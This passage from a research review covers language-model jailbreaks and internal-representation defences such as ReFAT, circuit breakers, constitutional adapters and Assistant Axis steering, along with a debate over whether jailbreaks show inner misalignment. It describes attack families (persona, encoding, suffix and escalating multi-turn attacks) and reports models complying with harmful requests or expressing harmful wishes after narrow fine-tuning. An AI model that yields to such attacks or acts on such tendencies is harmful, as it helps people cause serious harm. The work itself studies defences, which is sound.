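| Gemma-7B, original | 34.8 | 92.8 |
| Ordinary refusal training | 26.5 | 44.2 |
| Attacks on embeddings | 12.0 | 64.4 |
| ReFAT | 9.2 | 18.8 |

ReFAT roughly halved the success rate of written attacks on Llama-3 and cut it by almost three-quarters on Gemma. On Mistral-7B, it reduced the average success rate from 70.9% to 18.4%. The only attack used in training was removing one direction from the model's internal representations, so these results support the idea that many written attacks depend on a shared internal change.

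The other rows show that protecting the refusal direction does not fully account for resistance to written attacks. Latent adversarial training protected Llama-3 against written attacks almost as well as ReFAT did, yet removing the refusal direction still worked 45% of the time. On Gemma, training on embedding attacks left the model more exposed to removal of the direction than ordinary refusal training did, but far more resistant to written attacks. This may be partly because a written attack only weakens the direction, and a model can withstand that without withstanding complete removal. Written attacks may also depend on other changes that these methods happen to cover.

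ReFAT did little harm to performance in normal use. The share of harmless but alarming-sounding requests that the models answered went from 97.2% to 97.6% on Llama-3, from 89.2% to 88.7% on Gemma, and from 92.4% to 88.4% on Mistral. Ordinary refusal training had the same effect on Mistral. Llama-3's MT-Bench score fell from 7.24 to 6.98.

Yu and colleagues examined some of the suffixes that still worked on the trained Llama-3. These often made the model answer in another language or in an English dialect that was rare in its training. The researchers had calculated the refusal direction from ordinary English requests, and they suggest using more varied text. If that worked, it would mean that the remaining attacks weaken refusal in a form the training had not covered, and that the fix can be extended to them. They did not test this suggestion or try the attacks in conversations.

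### Defences that never see a jailbreak

Two methods from 2026 are designed to prepare a model for unfamiliar attacks without collecting examples of known ones. *Steering Beyond the Support*, a paper at the ICML conference, starts from a model's activations when it refuses a harmful request and pushes them in many directions to simulate what jailbreaks might do. It then trains a separate mechanism to steer these simulated states back towards refusal while leaving activations for harmless requests alone. The two steps alternate, so the mechanism keeps training on new simulated states.

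Attack success rates were mostly below 5% across three models and six well-known jailbreak families. As training continued, the simulated states also covered more of the region that real jailbreaks occupy. This is encouraging evidence that a defence can cover states that have not been observed, although well-known attacks are a fairly easy test of whether it can handle new attacks.

In *Constitutional Adapters*, Lowet and Kurzeja (2026) first tried training on successful and unsuccessful jailbreaks, but the results carried over poorly to unseen attacks. They then had a language model write about 18,000 stories and advice conversations illustrating Anthropic's constitution, the document that sets out how its Claude models should behave. None of these stories or conversations contained a harmful request or a jailbreak.

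The researchers used these documents to train an adapter, a small set of extra weights that developers can add to a model and turn up or down. They trained another adapter on similar documents about careful work that had no ethical content, then subtracted it to remove the effects of the documents' style. The table shows results for Qwen3.5-4B, averaged over three training runs of the adapter, alongside results for the simpler method of adding a refusal direction.

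| Measure | No defence | Refusal direction added | Constitutional adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success of rewriting attack | 44% | 4% | 3% |
| Success of escalating conversation | 99% | 91% | 75% |
| Success of another multi-turn attack | 95% | 88% | 59% |
| Harmless but alarming requests refused | 5% | 15% | 24% |
| Programming tasks solved | 46% | 44% | 25% |
| Tool-use tasks solved | 78% | 77% | 64% |

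The refusal direction almost eliminated the rewriting attack but barely affected the two conversational ones. This fits the results for circuit breakers, where a fix that worked on single prompts did little once the attacker built up a context. The constitutional adapter did better against the conversational attacks, but most of them still succeeded, and the adapter nearly halved the number of programming tasks the model could solve.

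Results also varied a lot between training runs. The escalating conversation still succeeded 83% of the time with one adapter and 65% with another. Lowet and Kurzeja found smaller and less consistent effects on three other model families, and did not test attackers who could optimise against the adapter.

Defences applied to internal representations may be much easier for some attackers to beat. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) breaks and then rebuilds an earlier defence that detects and adjusts concepts in a model's activations.

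### Avoiding the targeted state, or reaching it in another form

Circuit breakers closed most of the single-prompt routes that Zou and colleagues tested, and ReFAT weakened several with one internal change. Attacks spread over long conversations still worked, as did some that changed the language of the answer. If one of these attacks reaches the harmful internal state in an unfamiliar form, developers can extend the same fix by adding examples of that form. But if its activations are no different from those of a harmless conversation, any fix applied to them will disrupt harmless conversations too.

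For conversations, the evidence so far points towards avoidance. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that activations from these conversations mostly overlapped with those from harmless text, at least in the two dimensions they plotted. But their token classifier was trained only on single exchanges and had to label every token harmful or harmless, so it could have labelled an unfamiliar kind of harmful state harmless by default. A better test would be to train a new classifier on harmful and harmless conversations of similar length. If it could separate them, the harm would still be detectable in the activations, and a broader circuit breaker might work.

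The constitutional adapters offer a little evidence that some difference remains. They stopped more conversational attacks than the refusal direction did, and Lowet and Kurzeja report that this held at every level of over-refusal they compared, so greater caution alone would not explain the advantage. In a related version of the adapter, the directions responsible for the effect were almost perpendicular to the refusal direction. A defence against conversational attacks may therefore need to act on something that single-prompt fixes do not change.

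Attacks that add an image look more like an unfamiliar form, because the successful ones that Wei and colleagues studied stayed separate from harmless inputs in the model's activations, and a defence could still use that difference.

*NeuroArmor* (2026) relies on a similar difference in text. It compares a prompt's activations with those for safer versions of the same prompt, and intervenes only when the two are far enough apart. That threshold remains hard to set for harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. Developers extending a circuit breaker to conversations would probably face the same problem, because a fix is likely to interrupt more harmless discussions when attacks imitate them more closely.

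## What the number of routes reveals about the underlying disposition

A fix that stops some attacks but not others, as circuit breakers do, gives researchers a clue to why a model misbehaves. The number of exploit routes is a much weaker clue, because quite different structures inside a model can produce the same disposition, or stable tendency, with the same number of routes.

### Four structures that produce many routes

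A model may be fully able to help with a harmful request and have only a thin safeguard stopping it. Every attack then works by weakening that safeguard, so attacks that look different should have similar effects inside the model. Strengthening the safeguard should stop many of them, and removing it should make the model comply without any jailbreak. Safety training that changes little beyond the first few words of an answer would create this kind of safeguard.

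A tendency may instead be redundant, meaning that many components can each produce it. For example, an agent that cheats on tests might have several mechanisms that each favour cheating. Disabling one would change little, because the others would still produce the behaviour. Disabling several at once should have a much larger effect than the results of disabling each one alone suggest.

Alternatively, the model may never have learned the concept that the right behaviour depends on, as seems to have happened with KataGo and cyclic groups. Training on examples should then fix those examples and close variants, but not the whole class of failures. Ablation can't help, because there is no faulty part to remove.

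The model may also be able to play several characters, only some of them safe. Safety training makes a helpful, harmless assistant the default, and some attacks get the model to answer as another character. Keeping the model in its default character should stop those attacks, but not attacks that trick the default character.

| Structure | Overlap between routes | Transfer of patches | Effect of ablation |
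|---|---|---|---|
| Thin safeguard over an intact ability | High, since most attacks weaken the same signal | High for a fix to the safeguard, low for a fix to one wording | Removing the safeguard makes the model comply with plain requests |
| Redundant tendency | Partial, since different attacks may use different components | Low for a fix to one component | Removing one component does little, but removing several together does a lot |
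| Missing concept | Attacks share a feature that people can see but the model doesn't use | Low beyond close variants of the training examples | No removal produces the right behaviour |
| Several characters | High among attacks that change the character, low between those and other attacks | High among attacks that change the character | Removing what ties the model to its default makes other characters more likely, some of them harmless |

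These are expectations, not results, and a real model could combine several of the structures. None of them implies a particular number of routes.

### Twenty attacks on two models

Suppose the same 20 attacks work on models A and B, and each attack succeeds equally often on both. Their developers then apply the same fix, which blocks 18 of the attacks on A but only one on B. Before the fix, counting the attacks by wording or tactic would have given the same number for both models, so that number alone could not have predicted the difference.

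A needs at most two more fixes, while B might need 19 more, or just one if the remaining attacks share a weakness that the fix missed.

The result doesn't settle which structure B has, either. Low transfer is expected if the concept is missing, but B could also have a thin safeguard that this fix failed to strengthen. To find out, the developers would have to try other kinds of fix, compare activations under the 20 attacks, and check whether removing one direction makes B comply with plain requests.

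### One hundred and fifty models with the same safety training

The two models in the thought experiment are vulnerable to the same attacks but have different structures. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) found that real models can be vulnerable to different attacks despite nearly identical training.

Chang and colleagues started from 75 base models that other researchers had pretrained on 25 collections of text, called data recipes. The three models for each recipe differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the training data. Chang and colleagues put every base model through the same safety training twice, changing only the order of the examples, to produce 150 models with about a billion parameters each.

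They sampled 20 answers from every model to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts. A model's score on a prompt is the share of its answers that did not refuse, and all its scores together make up its jailbreak profile. The researchers measured how similar two profiles were by their correlation r, which is 1 when the scores rise and fall together perfectly. With only 20 answers per prompt, random variation would keep even two identical models below 1, so they corrected for it:

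corrected r = r ÷ √(ρₐ × ρ_b).

Here ρₐ and ρ_b are the reliabilities of the two profiles. The researchers estimated these reliabilities by splitting each model's answers in half and checking how well the halves agreed. In one group of 16 models, the correction raised the average correlation between same-run models from 0.932 to 0.985.

The table shows the results for all 150 models.

| Measure | Same pretraining run | Different run, same data | Different run, different data |
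|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between jailbreak profiles | 0.984 | 0.811 | 0.779 |
| Chance that a prompt that works at least 90% of the time on one model also does so on the other | 75.0% | 60.9% | 58.7% |
| Chance that the other model reverses a 10-to-20-point lead of one attack template over another | 2.2% | 25.3% | 26.6% |

Changing the pretraining run lowered the correlation by 0.173, while changing the data as well lowered it by only another 0.032. The order was the same for all 25 recipes. On one recipe, a similar gap between runs also appeared in models with 150 million and 300 million parameters, and in models that learned to refuse from different safety data.

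Even repeating a run with the same seed did not reproduce its profile. The researchers pretrained one of the models twice more, with identical starting weights and the data in the same order. The profiles from the original and repeated runs correlated at 0.844 on average, compared with 0.814 between runs of that recipe with different seeds. Graphics processors do not always carry out calculations in the same order, and the resulting tiny rounding differences can apparently grow into different weaknesses.

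A correlation of 0.811 is still high. The prompts that worked best on one model worked only about 7% less often on a model from another run on the same data. Much of this agreement arises because some attack templates are strong against every model and some requests are easy for every model to refuse. When Chang and colleagues removed both effects from 1,212 prompts combining 91 templates with 300 requests, the gap in correlation between pairs of models from the same run and pairs that share only their data grew from 0.210 to 0.525. The overall strength of a template therefore seems fairly consistent across runs, but which template defeats which request varies much more. The best template for one model was also the best for the other in 67% of pairs from the same run and 27% of pairs from different runs.

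### What one model's list can show

The data recipe affects how often a model fails to refuse more than it affects which prompts the model fails to refuse. It accounted for 49% of the variance in average non-refusal rates, the pretraining run for 32%, and the order of the safety examples for 19%. These shares are uncertain, and the data recipe's share could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 70%.

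A count of successful prompts is closer to this average than to the full profile, so it may partly reflect the training data. But a single model is a poor sample. Chang and colleagues found that comparing two recipes using one model from each reversed the ranking given by the full set of models 23.4% of the time.

A list of jailbreaks from one model is therefore weak evidence about how its data and safety training affect models in general, but much better evidence about that model. Repeating the safety training in a different order left the profile almost unchanged, and 50 random prompts were enough to identify a model's pretraining run among all 75 about 98% of the time. A developer who pretrains a replacement from scratch should expect the old list to be partly out of date, even if the recipe stays the same.

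The models are tiny by 2026 standards, and larger ones might vary less between runs. The automated judge also missed many refusals. It put the average non-refusal rate at 52.8%, which the researchers adjusted to 27.8% after checking a sample by hand. In a separate check, two of the researchers labelled 1,200 answers from four models and still found a gap between runs (0.156 by their labels, 0.203 by the judge's), so the judge's errors probably did not cause it. The profiles record only whether a model refused, so they describe the safeguard and not the harm someone could do with the answers.

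### Different lists from a similar safeguard

Chang and colleagues also examined the refusal directions of 12 models from three pretraining runs on one recipe. The models failed to refuse 22% to 30% of plain harmful requests before ablation, and 80% to 98% after the researchers removed each model's own refusal direction. Removing a random direction from three of the models changed the failure rate by at most 2.5 percentage points.

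The refusal directions from different runs were nearly perpendicular, and removing another run's direction from a model had almost no effect. Models that learn separately can represent the same thing along different directions, so this doesn't show that the runs refuse in different ways. To account for this, the researchers calculated a rotation that lines up one model's activations with another's on the same text. After rotation, removing the other run's direction had at least half the effect of removing the model's own direction in 11 of the 12 models, and 90% of it on average. Rotated directions that lined up better with the model's own did not always have a larger effect, so the two may not be exactly equivalent.

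In another experiment, they changed one number per prompt. They took two models from different runs and measured how strongly each prompt activated the refusal direction in one of them. They then set the other model's component along its own refusal direction to match. In the first three pairs, this raised the correlation between the profiles from about 0.82 to 0.90, while models from the same run reach about 0.98. The change therefore covered

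(0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (0.98 − 0.82) = 0.5,

or half the distance. Across all 12 pairings the average was 49%. Assigning the same numbers to the wrong prompts drove the profiles further apart.

These models fit the thin-safeguard row of the table best, but different jailbreaks work on them. About half of the difference seems to come from how strongly each prompt activates a safeguard that is similar across the models. The rest is unexplained, and the experiment covered only one recipe and one layer. Still, it would probably have been wrong here to infer from two different lists of jailbreaks that the models refuse by different mechanisms.

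### Does a disabled component grow back?

Ablation gives a less clear answer when a model shows self-repair, because a behaviour that survives the loss of a component looks redundant.

McGrath and colleagues measured the Hydra effect in a 7-billion-parameter model, using 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as which sport an athlete plays. They replaced one layer's output with its output on a different prompt. At the middle layers, changes in later layers made up for about 70% of the drop in the score of the model's preferred answer. Some of this came from another attention layer that increased its contribution. The rest came from late layers that normally lower the preferred answer's score and did so less after the replacement.

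The repair is less dependable than that average suggests. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* reports that when a single attention head was removed on ordinary text, the amount of repair varied greatly from word to word. It was sometimes larger than the loss, so the model predicted better without the head. Perhaps 30% of the repair came from normalisation, a step that rescales the activations to a standard size. Removing a head tends to make the activations smaller, and the rescaling then amplifies whatever is left, without any other component having to take over.

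Suppose one component adds 10 to an answer's score, and a later component reacts by subtracting 7, leaving 3. When researchers remove the first component, the later one no longer subtracts anything, so the score falls by only 3. The model has no backup, even though it seems to have repaired 70% of the damage.

Ahmad and colleagues explain self-repair in general this way, and part of their evidence comes from the weights of the unmodified models. The more closely a component's input weights lined up with the main signal, the more strongly it tended to respond when they changed that signal, with rank correlations between 0.55 and 0.82 in the four models. Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the response in the cases they checked, compared with 30% in the earlier study, which used different tasks and interventions.

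They also point out that ablations vary in strength, and that researchers seldom control how strong they are. Suppose a neuron's activation is 6 on a true statement and 2 on a matching false one, so the neutral value is 4. Setting the activation to zero on the true statement moves it from 2 above neutral to 4 below, which reverses the signal and doubles its strength instead of removing it. On the false statement, setting it to zero moves the activation from 2 below neutral to 4 below, which doubles the signal without reversing it. "Deleting" a neuron may therefore have quite different effects in two studies.

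A failure that survives the removal of one component is therefore weak evidence that several parts of the model carry the tendency. Stronger evidence would be that removing either of two components has little effect but removing both has a large one. McGrath and colleagues also warn that a component may be important even if removing it has only a small effect. All of this work concerns predicting words or judging facts, so self-repair of refusal or harmful behaviour could look different.

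Redundancy also has no fixed relation to the number of exploit routes. Ten components could carry a tendency that only one kind of prompt triggers. Redundancy in the safeguard can even reduce the number of successful attacks, as it did when Coalson and Hong trained a model to refuse through several directions.

### Are jailbreaks evidence of misalignment?

The LessWrong post *Jailbreaking is Empirical Evidence for Inner Misalignment and Against Alignment by Default* draws a much larger conclusion from long lists of jailbreaks, presenting them as evidence of inner misalignment. A model with inner misalignment can behave well in training but has learned something other than what its developers intended, and the difference shows when conditions change.

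The argument is limited to plainly harmful requests, such as one for a nerve agent recipe. A model trained on most of the internet should have learned that helping is wrong, and nobody rewarded it during training for giving such recipes. AI companies also have strong reasons to stop jailbreaks. Yet models fail when someone translates the request, puts it in the past tense, encodes it or places it inside a data file, and new tactics appear whenever developers patch the old ones. The post concludes that models have learned narrow substitutes for the rule against helping people cause serious harm. It treats this as evidence against "alignment by default", the view that capable models will naturally pick up human values from their training data.

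One objection is that these are ordinary robustness failures, like those of an image classifier fooled by faint noise. According to the post, though, models seem to have learned the rule and break it anyway. That is plausible for some attacks, such as images that get vision-language models to comply with harmful requests even though the models' activations still differ from those for harmless ones. It is doubtful for encoded requests, which a model may not represent as harmful at all.

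If a model lacks the relevant concept, other tactics should keep working after developers close one. But the same would happen if the model had a thin safeguard and developers patched one wording or tactic at a time. Broader fixes can help separate these explanations, and their results favour the thin safeguard. Training on perturbed embeddings, without any written jailbreaks, weakened several kinds of attack, and a correction derived from one kind of jailbreak often stopped other kinds.

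A thin safeguard still supports a modest version of the argument, because it means that training did not teach the model to refuse harmful requests in every form. It does not show that the model is pursuing some other goal, which is the more alarming meaning of inner misalignment. Differences between pretraining runs also suggest that some gaps are accidents. If every gap came from a narrow rule learned from the training data, models with the same data and safety training should fail on the same prompts more consistently than they do.

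### Switching to another character

A commenter objected that the post wrongly treats a language model as a single agent. On this view, the model can simulate many characters, and a jailbreak that assigns it a lawless persona replaces the assistant with another character without changing the assistant's values. The commenter would likewise explain many-shot prompts and escalating conversations as a gradual drift into another character.

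*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) sets out a similar view in more detail. It proposes that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters and that later training refines one of them, the Assistant. This would explain why a model trained to write insecure code can express a wish to harm people in unrelated conversations, but doesn't if the training prompts explicitly ask for insecure code. Someone who slips flaws into code unasked is probably malicious, while someone who adds them on request may just be following instructions. Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a model's behaviour the theory explains.

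*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) provides the best test of its relevance to jailbreaks. The researchers had three open models, with 27 to 70 billion parameters, play 275 roles, and recorded the activations. These differed mainly along one dimension, with consultants and reviewers at one end and ghosts and bards at the other. The researchers then computed an "Assistant Axis", the average activation of the default assistant minus the average over the roles. Jailbreaks that assigned a persona produced harmful responses 65% to 89% of the time, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the same questions without a jailbreak.

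To hold a model near its default character, they set a minimum τ for the component of its activation h along the axis v:

h ← h − v × min(h · v − τ, 0).

If v has length 1 and τ is 5, an activation with a component of 2 along v is raised to 5, while one with a component of 7 is unchanged. Raising low components this way cut harmful responses to persona jailbreaks by nearly 60% on the two models tested, without lowering overall performance on tests of instruction-following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. The researchers seem to have chosen the settings using the same jailbreaks, so the reduction may be smaller on new ones.

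This result fits the several-characters row fairly well, because one fix weakened attacks that use many different personas. When the researchers pushed the models towards the assistant end of the axis, the models mostly gave harmless answers instead of refusing, so the axis is probably not just the refusal direction. Leaving the default character did not always lead to harm. Angel and demon roles were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon role led to more harmful answers.

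The evidence that other jailbreaks also work by changing the character is much weaker. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes an internal feature that responds strongly to persona jailbreaks. When a random persona jailbreak is compared with a random jailbreak of another kind, the feature is stronger on the persona jailbreak about 93% of the time. The paper's examples of jailbreaks that do not depend on a new persona include requests framed as history research or fiction. However, Ball and colleagues found that a correction taken from meaningless suffixes also stopped persona jailbreaks. The several-characters structure would predict this only if the suffixes change the character too, which researchers could check by measuring the Assistant Axis under suffix attacks.

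The commenter accepts that many jailbreaks leave the assistant in place, but says it has been "conned" in those cases. If a user invents a sad story that would make helping reasonable, the fault may lie in the assistant's judgement rather than its values. Another commenter objects that strings of gibberish can't persuade a model of anything false. Encodings don't easily fit this explanation either, because they disguise a request without giving a reason to grant it.

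Andreoletti, defending the post's argument, replies that what matters is whether the whole system is safe. On this reading, alignment by default predicts that developers can easily train a good character and can easily make it dominant even when someone is trying to displace it. Andreoletti considers jailbreaks strong evidence against the prediction about dominance and weaker evidence against the one about training. Lu and colleagues support the point about dominance, since they conclude that training ties models only loosely to the assistant character. In their tests, models drifted away from it even in therapy-like conversations and discussions about AI consciousness, where nobody was attempting a jailbreak.
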